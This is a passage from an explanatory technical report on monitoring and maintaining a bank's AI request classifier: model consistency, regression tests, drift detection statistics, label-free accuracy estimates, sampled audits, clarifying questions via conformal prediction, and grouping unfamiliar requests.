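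At temperature zero, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical output every time. On questions about filings, Llama 3.3 was consistent in 75% of runs and Mistral Medium in 56%. GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion parameters, was consistent in only 12.5% of runs on every task. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work.

That conclusion goes too far. Only one model performed so badly, and with 16 runs even a perfect result is compatible with a true consistency of about 81%. Khatchadourian and Franco work for IBM, which makes one of the two most consistent models. They cite work by Thinking Machines Lab, a US AI company, which traced much of the variation to how servers group requests into batches and showed that engineers can remove this variation. It comes from the software that runs a model and doesn't have to increase with the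 model's size.

The study also measured whether the text was identical, a stricter test than a bank's classifier needs. Two answers can contain different explanations and still give the same intent. All the models except GPT-OSS-120B were perfectly consistent when they wrote database queries, which have a fixed form, so short labels from a fixed list may vary less than long answers. Variation can still affect accuracy. Khatchadourian and Franco cite research by Baldwin and colleagues that found accuracy differing by up to 15% between runs at temperature zero.

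A bank can limit these changes by using a fixed version of the model, setting the temperature to zero and allowing only labels on its list. It should also record the model version, instructions and answer for each request, so that staff can find out what changed. Even with a fixed version, the software around the model can still affect its answers. Khatchadourian and Franco recount that in September 2025 Anthropic traced faulty answers from Claude to an error in the software that selects each word. The error affected only certain batch sizes.

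The bank therefore also needs a standing test set, which it reruns whenever it edits the instructions or the supplier changes the model, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes. The set should include ordinary requests, out-of-scope requests that resemble those the classifier covers, and many examples of the messages that do the most harm when misread, such as fraud reports. US banks have to set this routine themselves because the federal guidance on models excludes generative AI.

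Staff should compare the answers message by message, because improvements on some messages can hide new errors on others. Let $b$ be the number of messages that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and $c$ the number for which the reverse is true. McNemar's test, which Rodrigues and Vas use to compare their classifiers, calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the two versions are equally accurate, a test value above 3.84 occurs by chance only about 5% of the time. Suppose the new version misclassifies 30 of 1,000 test messages that the old version got right, and corrects 10 that the old version got wrong. Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but the test value is (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If several of the 30 are fraud reports, the bank should keep the old version until it has fixed the problem, whatever the overall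 score.

When a supplier announces that it will retire a model version, the bank should run the old and new versions side by side while both are available. Running the old version twice beforehand shows how many answers change without any update. The bank should also adjust the prompt for the new model, because a prompt that made the old model reject about the right number of requests may make the new one reject too many or too few.

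## Detecting that the stream of requests has changed

Checking each message for unfamiliar content can miss a change in the stream as a whole. When card payments fail at the invented bank, "card payment declined" grows from 3% of requests to 20%, but each of those messages is familiar and in scope. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a similar problem for companies that sell access to language models. Someone who wants to copy a model sends it many queries that are individually plausible, and the company can recognise the attempt only by comparing a window of traffic with normal use.

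Tracking accuracy would be the most direct check, but the bank learns what a customer wanted late or never. A misrouted customer may complain weeks later, phone the bank or give up. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that early methods for detecting change relied on correct labels, which the bank usually doesn't have yet when it needs to raise the alarm. Several other checks need no labels, but each misses some changes that labelled messages would reveal.

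### The mix of predicted intents

The cheapest check uses only the intents that the classifier already assigns. The bank counts how often each intent occurs in an ordinary period, counts again this week, and summarises the difference in one number, the population stability index. If $e_i$ is the share of intent $i$ in the ordinary period and $a_i$ is its share now, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

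No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Banks have long used the index in credit scoring to check whether loan applicants still resemble those used to build the model. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), it has also become the standard measure for categorical data in tools that monitor language models. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change.

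Suppose a bank sorts its requests into cards, transfers and "other". Cards fall from 50% to 40% of requests, transfers stay at 30%, and "other" rises from 20% to 30%. Cards contribute −0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, transfers contribute nothing, and "other" contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.041. The total is 0.063, which is too low to trigger an alert even though the share of "other" requests has grown by half.

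du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, discuss several alternatives. One is the largest relative change in any category. Another divides each category's change by $\sqrt{e_i(1-e_i)}$ and averages the results, giving common categories more weight. They suggest treating an average above 0.1 as significant in practice. A third, the overlap, adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category.

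The table applies all four to the three-category example and to the invented bank's new product. For the product, it assumes that the 50 intents were equally common and that the classifier assigns all 4,000 additional out-of-scope requests to the same intent, which grows from 2% of predictions to 5.9%:

| Measure | Three categories | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 0.063 | 0.044 |
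| Largest relative change | 50% | 196% |
| Weighted effect size | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Overlap | 90% | 96% |

Only the largest relative change makes the new product obvious, because the other measures add up changes over all 50 intents, and 49 of them have hardly moved. But rare intents can double by chance. An intent that normally gets 20 messages a week will often get 25 or 15, so the bank should set a minimum count or a looser limit for such intents. du Pisanie and colleagues recommend a stricter limit where an inaccurate model could cause greater losses, which for a request classifier would mean intents such as fraud reports.

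All four measures fail if the classifier scatters the new requests across its existing intents. If it spread the 4,000 messages evenly over all 50 intents, the predicted mix would not change.

The usual levels also don't depend on the number of messages or categories. With 50 equally common intents and 500 messages, an unchanged stream gives an index of about 0.1 by chance. With 100,000 messages, it gives about 0.0005. To find a suitable level, du Pisanie and colleagues draw many random samples of the right size from the old mix, calculate the index for each, and use the value that 95% of the results fall below.

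With 100,000 messages a week, however, that level would be so low that trivial changes would exceed it. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, the share of men in a sample of 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%. A fixed level, on the other hand, can miss a large change. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes simulated data with a change large enough to give an index of about 0.25, but the index was below that level in 27.5% of the samples.

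The bank can avoid both problems by calculating the index for each ordinary week of the past year and setting the alert just above the usual range. This allows for weeks that differ by more than chance, for example because of paydays and holidays. *High-quality Conversational Systems* (2022) similarly recommends establishing a baseline, either before launch or from verified logs, before looking for drift in a chatbot's intents.

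### Comparing the messages themselves

New requests that disappear into the predicted mix may still be visible in the embeddings. A two-sample test measures whether two sets of messages, such as last spring's and this week's, could plausibly come from the same distribution. The best-known test for embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a similarity function $k$ (the kernel) that is near 1 for almost identical messages and near 0 for very different ones. For old messages $x$ and new messages $y$,

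$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where the bars stand for averages over pairs. If the two sets are alike, messages are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is large, the bank pools all the messages, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the result, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real value exceeds 950 of the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

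The test becomes much weaker when only a small part of the stream has changed. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 among old requests, 0.60 among questions about the new product, and 0.25 between the two groups. Comparing the two groups gives 0.30 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.40. But the new questions make up only about 4% of this week's requests, and the result shrinks with the square of that share, so comparing all of this week's requests with the old ones gives about 0.04² × 0.40 = 0.00064. The bank would need a very large sample to distinguish this from zero.

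It helps to run the test separately for each predicted intent. If all 4,000 new questions go to one intent, they make up about two-thirds of that intent's messages, and squaring that share reduces the result by only a little more than half. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, lists such checks on parts of the data as a way to find failures that don't show up in totals. The bank could also test each channel and language separately. But testing 50 intents creates 50 chances of a false alarm, which the bank must allow for.

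The bank can also train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. It mixes equal numbers of both, trains on half of the mixture and tests on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can't do better than chance, which is 50%. Suppose it correctly labels every question about the new product, which is 4% of the new messages and so 2% of the mixture, but does no better than chance on everything else. Its accuracy is then 2% + 49%, or 51%. With 20,000 test messages, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points, so 51% is about 2.8 standard errors above chance. With 500 test messages, 51% would be less than one standard error above chance.

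This method lets staff read the messages that the classifier most confidently identifies as new. If most of them mention gold or funds, staff know what has changed.

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test that requires no training. The bank pools its old and new messages and counts how many old messages are nearest to another old message. If the two sets are the same size, about half of the old messages should have an old message as their nearest neighbour when nothing has changed, and more should when the new messages form clusters of their own. The test is designed for sets of very different sizes, which would suit a bank comparing one day with a whole year. The paper tests it on artificial text and on false statements by language models, but not on customers' requests.

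IBM researchers developed a method for detecting drift in customers' requests and report that it has proved effective for several of the company's clients (Rabinovich, Vetzler and colleagues, *Reliable and Interpretable Drift Detection in Streams of Short Texts*, 2023). According to a review, *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (2023), the method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an embedding and then tries to restore it, on the original requests. If the autoencoder restores new requests less accurately, so that the angle between their embeddings and the restored versions exceeds a threshold, the system reports drift.

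Most of the requests in IBM's data had fewer than five words, and the researchers used text generators to expand the collection to 600,000 requests. They then simulated gradual change, sudden change, no change and a short-lived anomaly. The anomaly matters because a bank needs to respond differently to an outage of a few hours than to a new product, although both look the same in the first hour.

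All these tests depend on the embedding model. Chen and colleagues found that training a model as a classifier removes information about style, so its embeddings may not reveal a change in wording. *DetAIL* (2022) also cites experiments in which the drift detectors of the time worked better with shorter embeddings. The bank has to keep the embedding model fixed, because an update would change every message's embedding.

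None of these tests shows whether a change does any harm. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies of monitoring in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*. They stress that many shifts are harmless and that some failures cause no detectable shift. Engineers who get too many pointless alerts start to ignore them. In one of the review's examples, visits by younger users to a website suddenly drop. The cause might be a marketing campaign for older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a fault in the data, and the engineer can't tell which from the statistics alone. A bank can narrow down the cause of a shift much faster if it keeps a dated list of its outages, product launches, app updates and fee changes.

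### Tests that the bank can read every day

If the bank runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, assuming the days are independent. Testing once a month would avoid this, but customers would suffer from the errors in the meantime. Sequential tests let the bank check as often as it likes while keeping false alarms rare.

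Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a test that works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Before each message arrives, the monitor chooses a scoring function $f_t$ that should be high for new kinds of messages and low for old ones. The return on the bet is the new message's score minus the average score of $m$ stored messages from before any change, called the calibration set:

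$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i)$$

A stake is multiplied by $1 + \lambda r_t$, where $\lambda$ limits how much of it is at risk. Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

Suppose the score is 1 if a message mentions investing and 0 if it doesn't, and 10% of the calibration messages mention it. Each message that mentions investing multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 1.45, and any other message multiplies it by 0.95. While the share stays at 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95, which is 1, so the bet makes no money on average. If the share rises to 40%, the average becomes 1.15. A £1 stake placed when the share rises would typically exceed £1,000 after about 60 messages.

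Nobody knows when the change will come, and a stake placed too early may lose most of its value beforehand. The monitor therefore adds a new £1 stake at every message. The total, $M_t$, is easy to update:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

If the first message isn't about investing and the next two are, the total goes from £0.95 to £2.83 and then £5.55. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a level $1/\alpha$, such as £1,000. If nothing has changed, the stakes can't make a profit on average, so the expected total is at most the money put in, which is £1 per message. The average number of messages before a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000, however often the bank checks the total.

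The monitor can change its scoring function as messages arrive, as long as it chooses the function before seeing the next message and never trains it on the calibration set. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the monitor repeatedly estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to separate the messages before that point from those after it. One version uses embeddings. In another, a language model looks for topics that have become more or less common and turns them into yes-or-no questions about each message. A third averages the totals of the other two.

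The researchers compared these with monitors whose scoring rule stayed fixed, using a calibration set of 30. The adaptive monitors were generally faster at the same false-alarm level:

| Stream | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions, then the combination |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | The combination and language-model questions |
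| Doctors' edits to notes drafted by AI | The supplier updates the AI model | The combination and embeddings |

For the reviews, the language model came up with questions such as whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor was surprisingly slow to detect the change even with a written description of it, so a bank can't rely on guessing in advance what to watch for. Embeddings were better at detecting the medical software update because it changed the drafts in many ways at once, but staff found the language model's questions more useful for working out what had changed.

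These changes were far larger than the invented bank's. Suppose mentions of investing rise from 0.1% of requests to 4%. Even if the monitor already used the right question, it would need about 590 messages to reach £10,000. A calibration set of 30 messages would be useless here because it would most likely contain none about investing. The monitor would then estimate the normal share as zero, and its bets could never lose, even if nothing had changed. For topics this rare, the bank would need several thousand calibration messages.

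The false-alarm guarantee also needs adapting to a bank's volume. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, sets of 30 or more kept false alarms as rare as intended, up to a target of one in 10,000 messages on average. At that rate, the invented bank would have a false alarm about every 17 hours. If it tested a random sample of 100 messages a day, false alarms would average one every 100 days, but collecting 590 messages would take about six days. Sampling would also keep costs down, since monitoring one stream of 350 reviews with the language model typically cost $2.26.

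The test assumes that requests are independent and that their mix stays constant until the change it is meant to detect. A bank's requests follow the calendar, so a calibration set from a quiet Sunday could trigger an alarm every Monday. The bank should draw the calibration set from several whole weeks and compare requests around payday with those from earlier paydays.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

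The bank can't tell from an alarm that the stream has changed how many of the classifier's answers are now wrong. Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled messages, but each depends on something staying the same.

The simplest method estimates accuracy by averaging the classifier's highest percentage for each request. If the average is 88%, the estimated accuracy is 88%. This works only while the classifier is well calibrated, and a new intent breaks the calibration. In the earlier example of 1,600 requests with scores of about 80%, the estimate would be about 80%, although only half of the answers were right.

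Another method assumes label shift, in which the mix of intents changes but customers with each intent write as before. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses this assumption to detect changes as data arrive, without correct labels. It can also yield an estimate of accuracy. From labelled messages collected before launch, the bank knows how often the classifier assigns each intent to messages that really belong to intent $j$. The predicted mix must then satisfy

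$$P(\hat{y}=i) = \sum_j P(\hat{y}=i \mid y=j)\,P(y=j)$$

and the bank can solve these equations for the true mix.

For example, a classifier with only two intents might correctly label 90% of card requests and 80% of transfer requests. It would then label the other 20% of transfer requests "card". If it labels 55% of this week's messages "card", and $c$ is the true share of card requests, then 0.9$c$ + 0.2(1 − $c$) = 0.55, so $c$ = 50%. Accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80%, or 85%.

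Now suppose 10% of messages concern investments, which neither intent covers, and the classifier labels them all "card". The other 90% are still split evenly between cards and transfers. The predicted share of cards rises to 59.5%, and the equation gives $c$ = 56%. The estimated accuracy rises slightly, to 85.6%, but true accuracy falls to 76.5% (0.9 × 85%). The equation has no term for a third intent, so it counts the investment questions as additional card requests, which the classifier usually labels correctly.

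A bank can also train a second model to predict which of the classifier's answers are wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from JPMorgan's AI research group, uses these predicted errors in place of real ones and raises an alarm when they increase. The predictions needn't be perfect, because the researchers calibrate the alarm threshold to control false alarms. They report good results when the inputs or the mix of labels changed, and when the data changed over time.

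This method works only if the second model can recognise the kinds of messages that now cause errors. It learned from mistakes on old messages, so it has no examples of the mistakes that a new intent causes. If the classifier used to be right about nearly all messages that mention opening something in the app, the second model could well rate a question about opening an investment account as safe.

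None of these methods can detect a change in the correct category for a message. When the invented bank decides that "I don't recognise this payment" now belongs under "report fraud", the messages, the scores and every estimate based on them stay the same.

### A weekly audit

To measure accuracy directly, staff have to label a random sample of all messages, including those that the software handled confidently. At one minute each, 400 messages take less than seven hours. If 95% of the classifier's answers are normally right, the standard error of the weekly result is

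$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{400}} = 1.09 \text{ percentage points}$$

A fall to 92% is therefore a change of about 2.8 standard errors, from 20 expected errors to 32.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gives a formula for the smallest fall that such a check can reliably detect. If accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and the sample has $n$ messages, the fall must be at least

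$$\delta = \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the two $z$ values are 1.64 and 0.84, and the smallest detectable fall from 95% is about 2.9 points. One week's audit can therefore only just detect a fall to 92%, while four weeks of audits combined can detect a fall of about 1.4 points. At that false-alarm rate, the bank should expect two or three false alarms a year, so it makes sense to label another 400 messages before acting on an alarm.

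The audit is better at detecting a new kind of request, if staff record which messages fit no intent. If the share of these out-of-scope messages rises from 2% to 6%, the expected number in the sample rises from 8 to 24. This increase is 5.7 standard errors, so the bank would almost certainly notice it in the first week.

The audit's main weakness is that it can miss errors on rare intents. If an intent makes up 0.5% of traffic, the chance that a sample of 400 contains none of its messages is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or 13%. On average the sample contains two, which is too few to measure accuracy on that intent. Fraud reports could be this rare, and the classifier could start to miss half of them without visibly changing the weekly figure.

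The bank can look harder where rare but important messages are likely to be. Suppose 5% of messages contain words related to fraud or get more than a 1% fraud score from the classifier, and this group includes 80% of all fraud reports. Staff label 200 messages from the group and 200 from the rest. They would then see about 16 fraud reports a week instead of two. To get the overall accuracy, they weight each group's result by its share of traffic:

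$$\hat{A} = 0.05\,\hat{A}_{\text{risky}} + 0.95\,\hat{A}_{\text{rest}}$$

This raises the standard error of the overall figure by about a third. Sampling only the messages that the classifier labelled as fraud reports would miss the fraud reports it labelled as other intents.

A language model could label many more messages than staff can, but the bank would then have to monitor that model too. *MOSS* (2026) uses a language model to judge search results and recommendations. In case a supplier replaces that model without notice, the system records which model judged each run and compares the scores with those of earlier runs. A change in scores could come from either the judge or the data, so the bank also needs to rerun a standing test set on the judge, as it would for a prompted classifier.

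### Measures that improve while the service gets worse

Audits take staff time, so managers may prefer figures that the system produces automatically. Some of these figures can stay the same or improve while accuracy falls.

Şenol's experiment is an extreme example. Language models tracked a budget, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones through 100-turn conversations, and every turn included a question with an exact answer. GPT-4o-mini got 61% of the answers right in the first five turns and 8% in the last 20. Over the same period, its stability score, which measures how similar a model's replies are when it answers the same question several times, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This score is unrelated to the population stability index.

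The model probably settled on a wrong version of the facts and then reasoned from it consistently. When Şenol replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, GPT-4o-mini got 65% right from turn 21 onwards. The tasks were arithmetic and the models weren't the strongest available, so we can infer little about a bank's classifier from the size of the collapse. But a classifier can also be consistently wrong. If it sends every question about gold to the savings form, repeating a question will give the same wrong answer.

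The share of conversations that end without involving a member of staff can also mislead, because it counts a customer who gave up the same as one who got help. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) distinguishes between monitoring whether conversations reach completion, which shows a chatbot's business value, and monitoring the accuracy of its intent classifier. A bank needs both, because a customer can reach the right team and still not get an answer.

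Call volumes can also mislead, as a dispute at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows. The bank introduced a voice bot for incoming calls in June 2025, according to its staff's union. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes a system that identifies what callers want and passes them to a specialist where appropriate, much the same job as a request classifier's. In late July, the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. It claimed the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week (ITPro, *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*).

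The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union says that calls were increasing, the bank was offering overtime and team leaders had to answer phones. Crozier (2025) reports in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bank had reversed the cuts by 21 August. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it apologised to the employees.

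That statement doesn't mention call volumes. The union says management admitted it hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank had to concede that calls had risen. No source appears to link the rise to errors in how the bot classified calls. Customers may have called more for unrelated reasons, and the bot may have prevented 2,000 calls a week even as the total rose.

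A comparison group would have helped to show whether the bot was causing repeat calls. If a bank sends a random 10% of callers directly to staff, it can compare how often the two groups call again within a week. An outage or a wave of scams would affect both groups, so a difference between them would more likely come from the bot. The bank would still have to listen to a sample of the repeat calls to find out whether the bot had misunderstood the customer the first time.

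## Handling flagged requests and updating the classifier

When the system flags a request, the customer still needs an answer. The assistant can ask a question, refuse, or hand the request to staff. If many similar requests arrive, the bank should also update the classifier to handle them.

Refusing a request takes almost no effort and is fine when someone asks how long to boil lentils. It is a bad response to "Please block my late father's card", because the bank can help with that even if its classifier can't handle the request. When a request seems to concern banking, the bank should therefore either ask the customer a clarifying question or hand the request to staff. A question makes sense only if a few intents could plausibly fit.

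### Turning uncertainty into a question

Researchers from two Dutch universities and the bank ING developed a way to make this choice from the classifier's percentages (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024, *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*). Their method uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one and, under certain conditions, guarantees how often the set includes the right answer.

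The bank first needs a calibration set, made up of labelled messages that it didn't use for training. Each message gets a score of 1 minus the percentage that the classifier gave to the right intent, so a confident correct answer scores near 0 and a bad mistake near 1. The bank sorts the scores from smallest to largest. If there are $n$ messages and the bank accepts an error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off $q$ is the score in position

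$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 messages and an error rate of 5%, $k$ is 950. For a new message, the system keeps every intent whose score doesn't exceed the cut-off:

$$C(x) = \{\, i : 1 - p_i \le q \,\}$$

If the 950th score is 0.92, the system keeps every intent that the classifier gives at least 8%. For example, if a customer writes "my payment didn't go through", the classifier might give 48% to a declined card payment, 41% to a failed transfer and less than 8% to every other intent. The set then contains two intents, and the assistant asks which one the customer means.

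The guarantee assumes that the new message comes from the same source as the 999 calibration messages. The score of its correct intent is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950.

If the set contains one intent, the software acts on it. If it contains between two and seven, a language model uses the customer's message and the remaining options to write a question. If it contains more than seven, the assistant asks the customer to rephrase or hands over the request. Den Hengst and colleagues chose seven as the limit based on research on how much information people can handle at once.

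The published procedure has no separate rule for an empty set, which can occur when the classifier is most uncertain. For example, if the classifier gave each of 50 intents a probability of 2%, none would reach the 8% threshold. A bank should hand messages with empty sets to staff.

### Results on ING's messages

The researchers tested the method on six public collections and on about 20,000 Dutch messages from ING, sorted into 61 intents. These are some of the results. The third and fourth columns count only messages that the method didn't reject as too ambiguous:

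| Data and classifier | Target | Right intent in the set | Average options in a question | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, BERT | 99% | 99% | 2.7 | 0% |
| BANKING77, BERT | 97% | 98% | 2.8 | 4% |
| BANKING77, Google's Dialogflow CX | 90% | 91% | 2.6 | 2% |
| ING, a model similar to BERT | 90% | 91% | 3.5 | 11% |

On ING's data, the set contained a single intent only about 25% of the time, compared with 73% for BERT on BANKING77 and 97% on CLINC150. These public datasets made the task look much easier than it was for ING. About two-thirds of the bank's customers would have to answer a question, even though it accepted an error rate of 10%.

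Always showing the five most likely intents is a much simpler method, and it also included the right intent for 91% of ING's messages, without rejecting any. The conformal method still has an advantage because it gives some customers an immediate answer and shows the rest fewer options, but this gain is smaller than the word "guarantee" might suggest.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all messages. It doesn't ensure that 90% of the one-intent answers are right, and the software acts on those without asking. It also doesn't ensure 90% for each intent, so the sets could include the right intent for nearly all balance questions but only half of fraud reports. A bank with enough labelled fraud reports can calculate a separate cut-off for them. The bank should also apply its cost rule first, since a 2% chance of fraud justifies a hand-over but wouldn't put fraud in a set with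 an 8% minimum.

den Hengst and colleagues didn't test the questions on customers or examine their wording in depth, and their method has no rule for ending a conversation. A bank could easily create another of the "doom loops" that the CFPB described. One question, followed by a hand-over if the answer doesn't help, would be a sensible limit. The question should also include "none of these", because a customer with an out-of-scope request otherwise has to pick a wrong option.

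### Why the guarantee lapses when requests change

The argument about ranks holds only if new messages resemble the calibration messages. Suppose the microphone button now accounts for 20% of in-scope requests, and the set includes the right intent for only 80% of those transcripts. The share of all in-scope requests whose set includes the right intent then falls from 95% to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%. The method doesn't detect this drop, so the bank would have to label recent messages to find it. Den Hengst and colleagues leave drift to future work.

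The guarantee can't hold for out-of-scope requests, because the right intent isn't on the classifier's list. If the calibration set contains only in-scope messages, the invented bank's prediction sets will include the right intent for about 93% of all requests at launch (0.98 × 95%) and about 89% after the new product (0.94 × 95%).

Small sets can also be misleading. In the earlier example about buying gold, only the intent "open a savings account" reaches the 8% minimum, so the software opens the wrong form without asking.

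The researchers tried using large sets as a sign that a request was out of scope. With its ordinary settings, the method had an F1 score of only 0.07 on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. Tuning the settings on examples of such queries raised the score to 0.91, but the same settings would lead to more and longer questions for ordinary customers. On BANKING77, the tuned method scored 0.90, but the out-of-scope messages there were questions about flights, so the score doesn't measure how well the method detects out-of-scope requests that resemble in-scope ones.

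### NatWest's follow-up questions

A list of options helps when the customer knows which one applies, but someone who has lost money may not know. "£400 has gone from my account" could mean that a thief used the card, that the customer paid a scammer, or that a shop charged for goods it never sent. The British bank NatWest has developed an agent that asks questions until it can tell these cases apart.

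*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sorts cases into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. The agent is a model with no extra training, prompted with the bank's policies and the order in which to investigate. A second agent checks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and directs them to a more suitable channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. In tests, its precision and recall for these hand-overs were both above 90%, but it could still miss nearly one in ten customers who should be handed over.

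The bank had no labelled chats, so the researchers simulated customers by giving language models transcripts of past phone calls, along with customer and transaction details, and having them talk to the agent. They could then compare the agent's classification with the recorded outcome of the case. In what Atreya and colleagues call preliminary testing, on about 3,000 cases, GPT-5 improved accuracy by 30.6%, GPT-4.1 by 27.7%, and Claude Sonnet 3, the weakest of the five models, by 20.0%.

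These gains are relative to NatWest's older phone-menu system, and the paper gives no absolute accuracy for either. A relative gain of 30.6% would bring the agent to about 78% accuracy if the menu had sorted 60% of the cases correctly, but only to about 52% if the menu had sorted 40% correctly. A menu is also easier to outperform than an employee who can ask the same questions as the agent.

When the bank's own experts played customers, the gain was 16.0%, about half as large as with simulated customers. Part of the gap may be due to timing, because the researchers kept improving the agent after feedback from the experts. The simulated customers may also be unusually helpful, because each worked from the transcript of a completed call, in which an employee may already have drawn out the important facts.

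The tests used historical cases, so they can't show how the agent would handle a type of scam that appeared afterwards. The agent also blocks messages that aren't in English, which could shut out some customers while they are losing money. Atreya and colleagues, who all work for NatWest, describe the agent as deployed but report no results from its use with customers.

Follow-up questions could make a classifier depend less on how customers word their requests. If a customer describes a new scam in unfamiliar terms, the answer to "Did you approve the payment yourself?" may still be clear. The classifier will need an update only if the new cases require a different question or need to go to a different team.

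### Grouping the flagged messages

Staff can't read every flagged message, so the bank needs to sort them into groups. The usual method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres among the embeddings. It assigns each message to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its messages, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Researchers call grouping messages to find missing categories "new intent discovery".

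In *Generalized Intent Discovery*, Mou, He and colleagues (2022) removed the labels from messages in some of BANKING77's intents and trained a model to group those messages while still recognising the known intents. When 20% of the intents were unlabelled, the model put 81.8% of their test messages in the right group. This fell to 72.3% when 40% were unlabelled and 62.6% when 60% were. Accuracy on the known intents stayed near 93%. Newer embeddings would probably do better.

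The researchers also gave the model the right number of new intents, which a bank doesn't know. In a test on CLINC150 with 60 new intents, an automatic estimate was only 47, and accuracy on the new intents fell from 91.9% to 74.9%. Most of that loss was unavoidable because each group could match only one intent, which left 13 intents without a group and limited accuracy to 47/60, or 78%. It is therefore safer to create too many groups and let staff merge them than to combine two needs in one group.

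A real set of flagged messages is also much messier. Performance declined when Mou and colleagues added messages with no clear intent, when some new intents were rarer than others, and when known requests were mixed in. When known requests made up 15% of the set, their method grouped the new ones worse than an older method did. At the invented bank, about half of the flagged messages are false alarms even after the new product arrives.

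Capital One, a US bank, has tried grouping on less orderly text. *Towards Theme Detection in Personal Finance Questions* (Qiu, Faulkner and Ezen Can, 2021) used public questions from an internet forum because the bank's call transcripts were private. It grouped individual sentences, so that one question could contribute to several themes. The best version identified the correct topic, out of 72, for about 46% of the test questions, but it needed 700 groups, which would be a lot for staff to name.

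k-means beat a more sophisticated method, HDBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of groups in advance and can leave odd messages ungrouped. Wang and Mine (2024), in *One Stone, Four Birds*, recommend HDBSCAN for noisy messages for exactly that reason. A bank could try both on a week of flagged messages, since the comparison takes little time.

A large language model can make the groups easier to read. In *NILC* (Wang, Yang and Lin, 2025), the model reads about ten messages from a group and writes one question that represents them. The system uses the embedding of that question as a second centre for the group. The model also rewrites ambiguous or very short messages so that the system can place them more reliably. *NILC* reports better results than earlier methods on six collections, but it also reports that most earlier methods that used large language models did worse than the best ones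 without them. The method still needs the number of intents in advance.

### A new intent or new wording

After requests are grouped, bank staff still have to decide what to do with each group. The most useful test is whether an existing action would solve the customer's problem. If 200 rambling transcripts are all about a lost card, the group contains new wording for an existing intent, and the bank should add examples to that intent. If the existing action would send customers to the wrong place, the bank needs a new intent, even if the messages use familiar words.

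A new intent can route messages to staff instead of triggering an automatic action. For example, the bank could create an intent for bereavement and always send those messages to a specialist team. This would be worthwhile even for a few messages a week, because an error could be very upsetting. For a short-lived problem such as a one-day outage, a temporary notice in the app is often better than a new intent.

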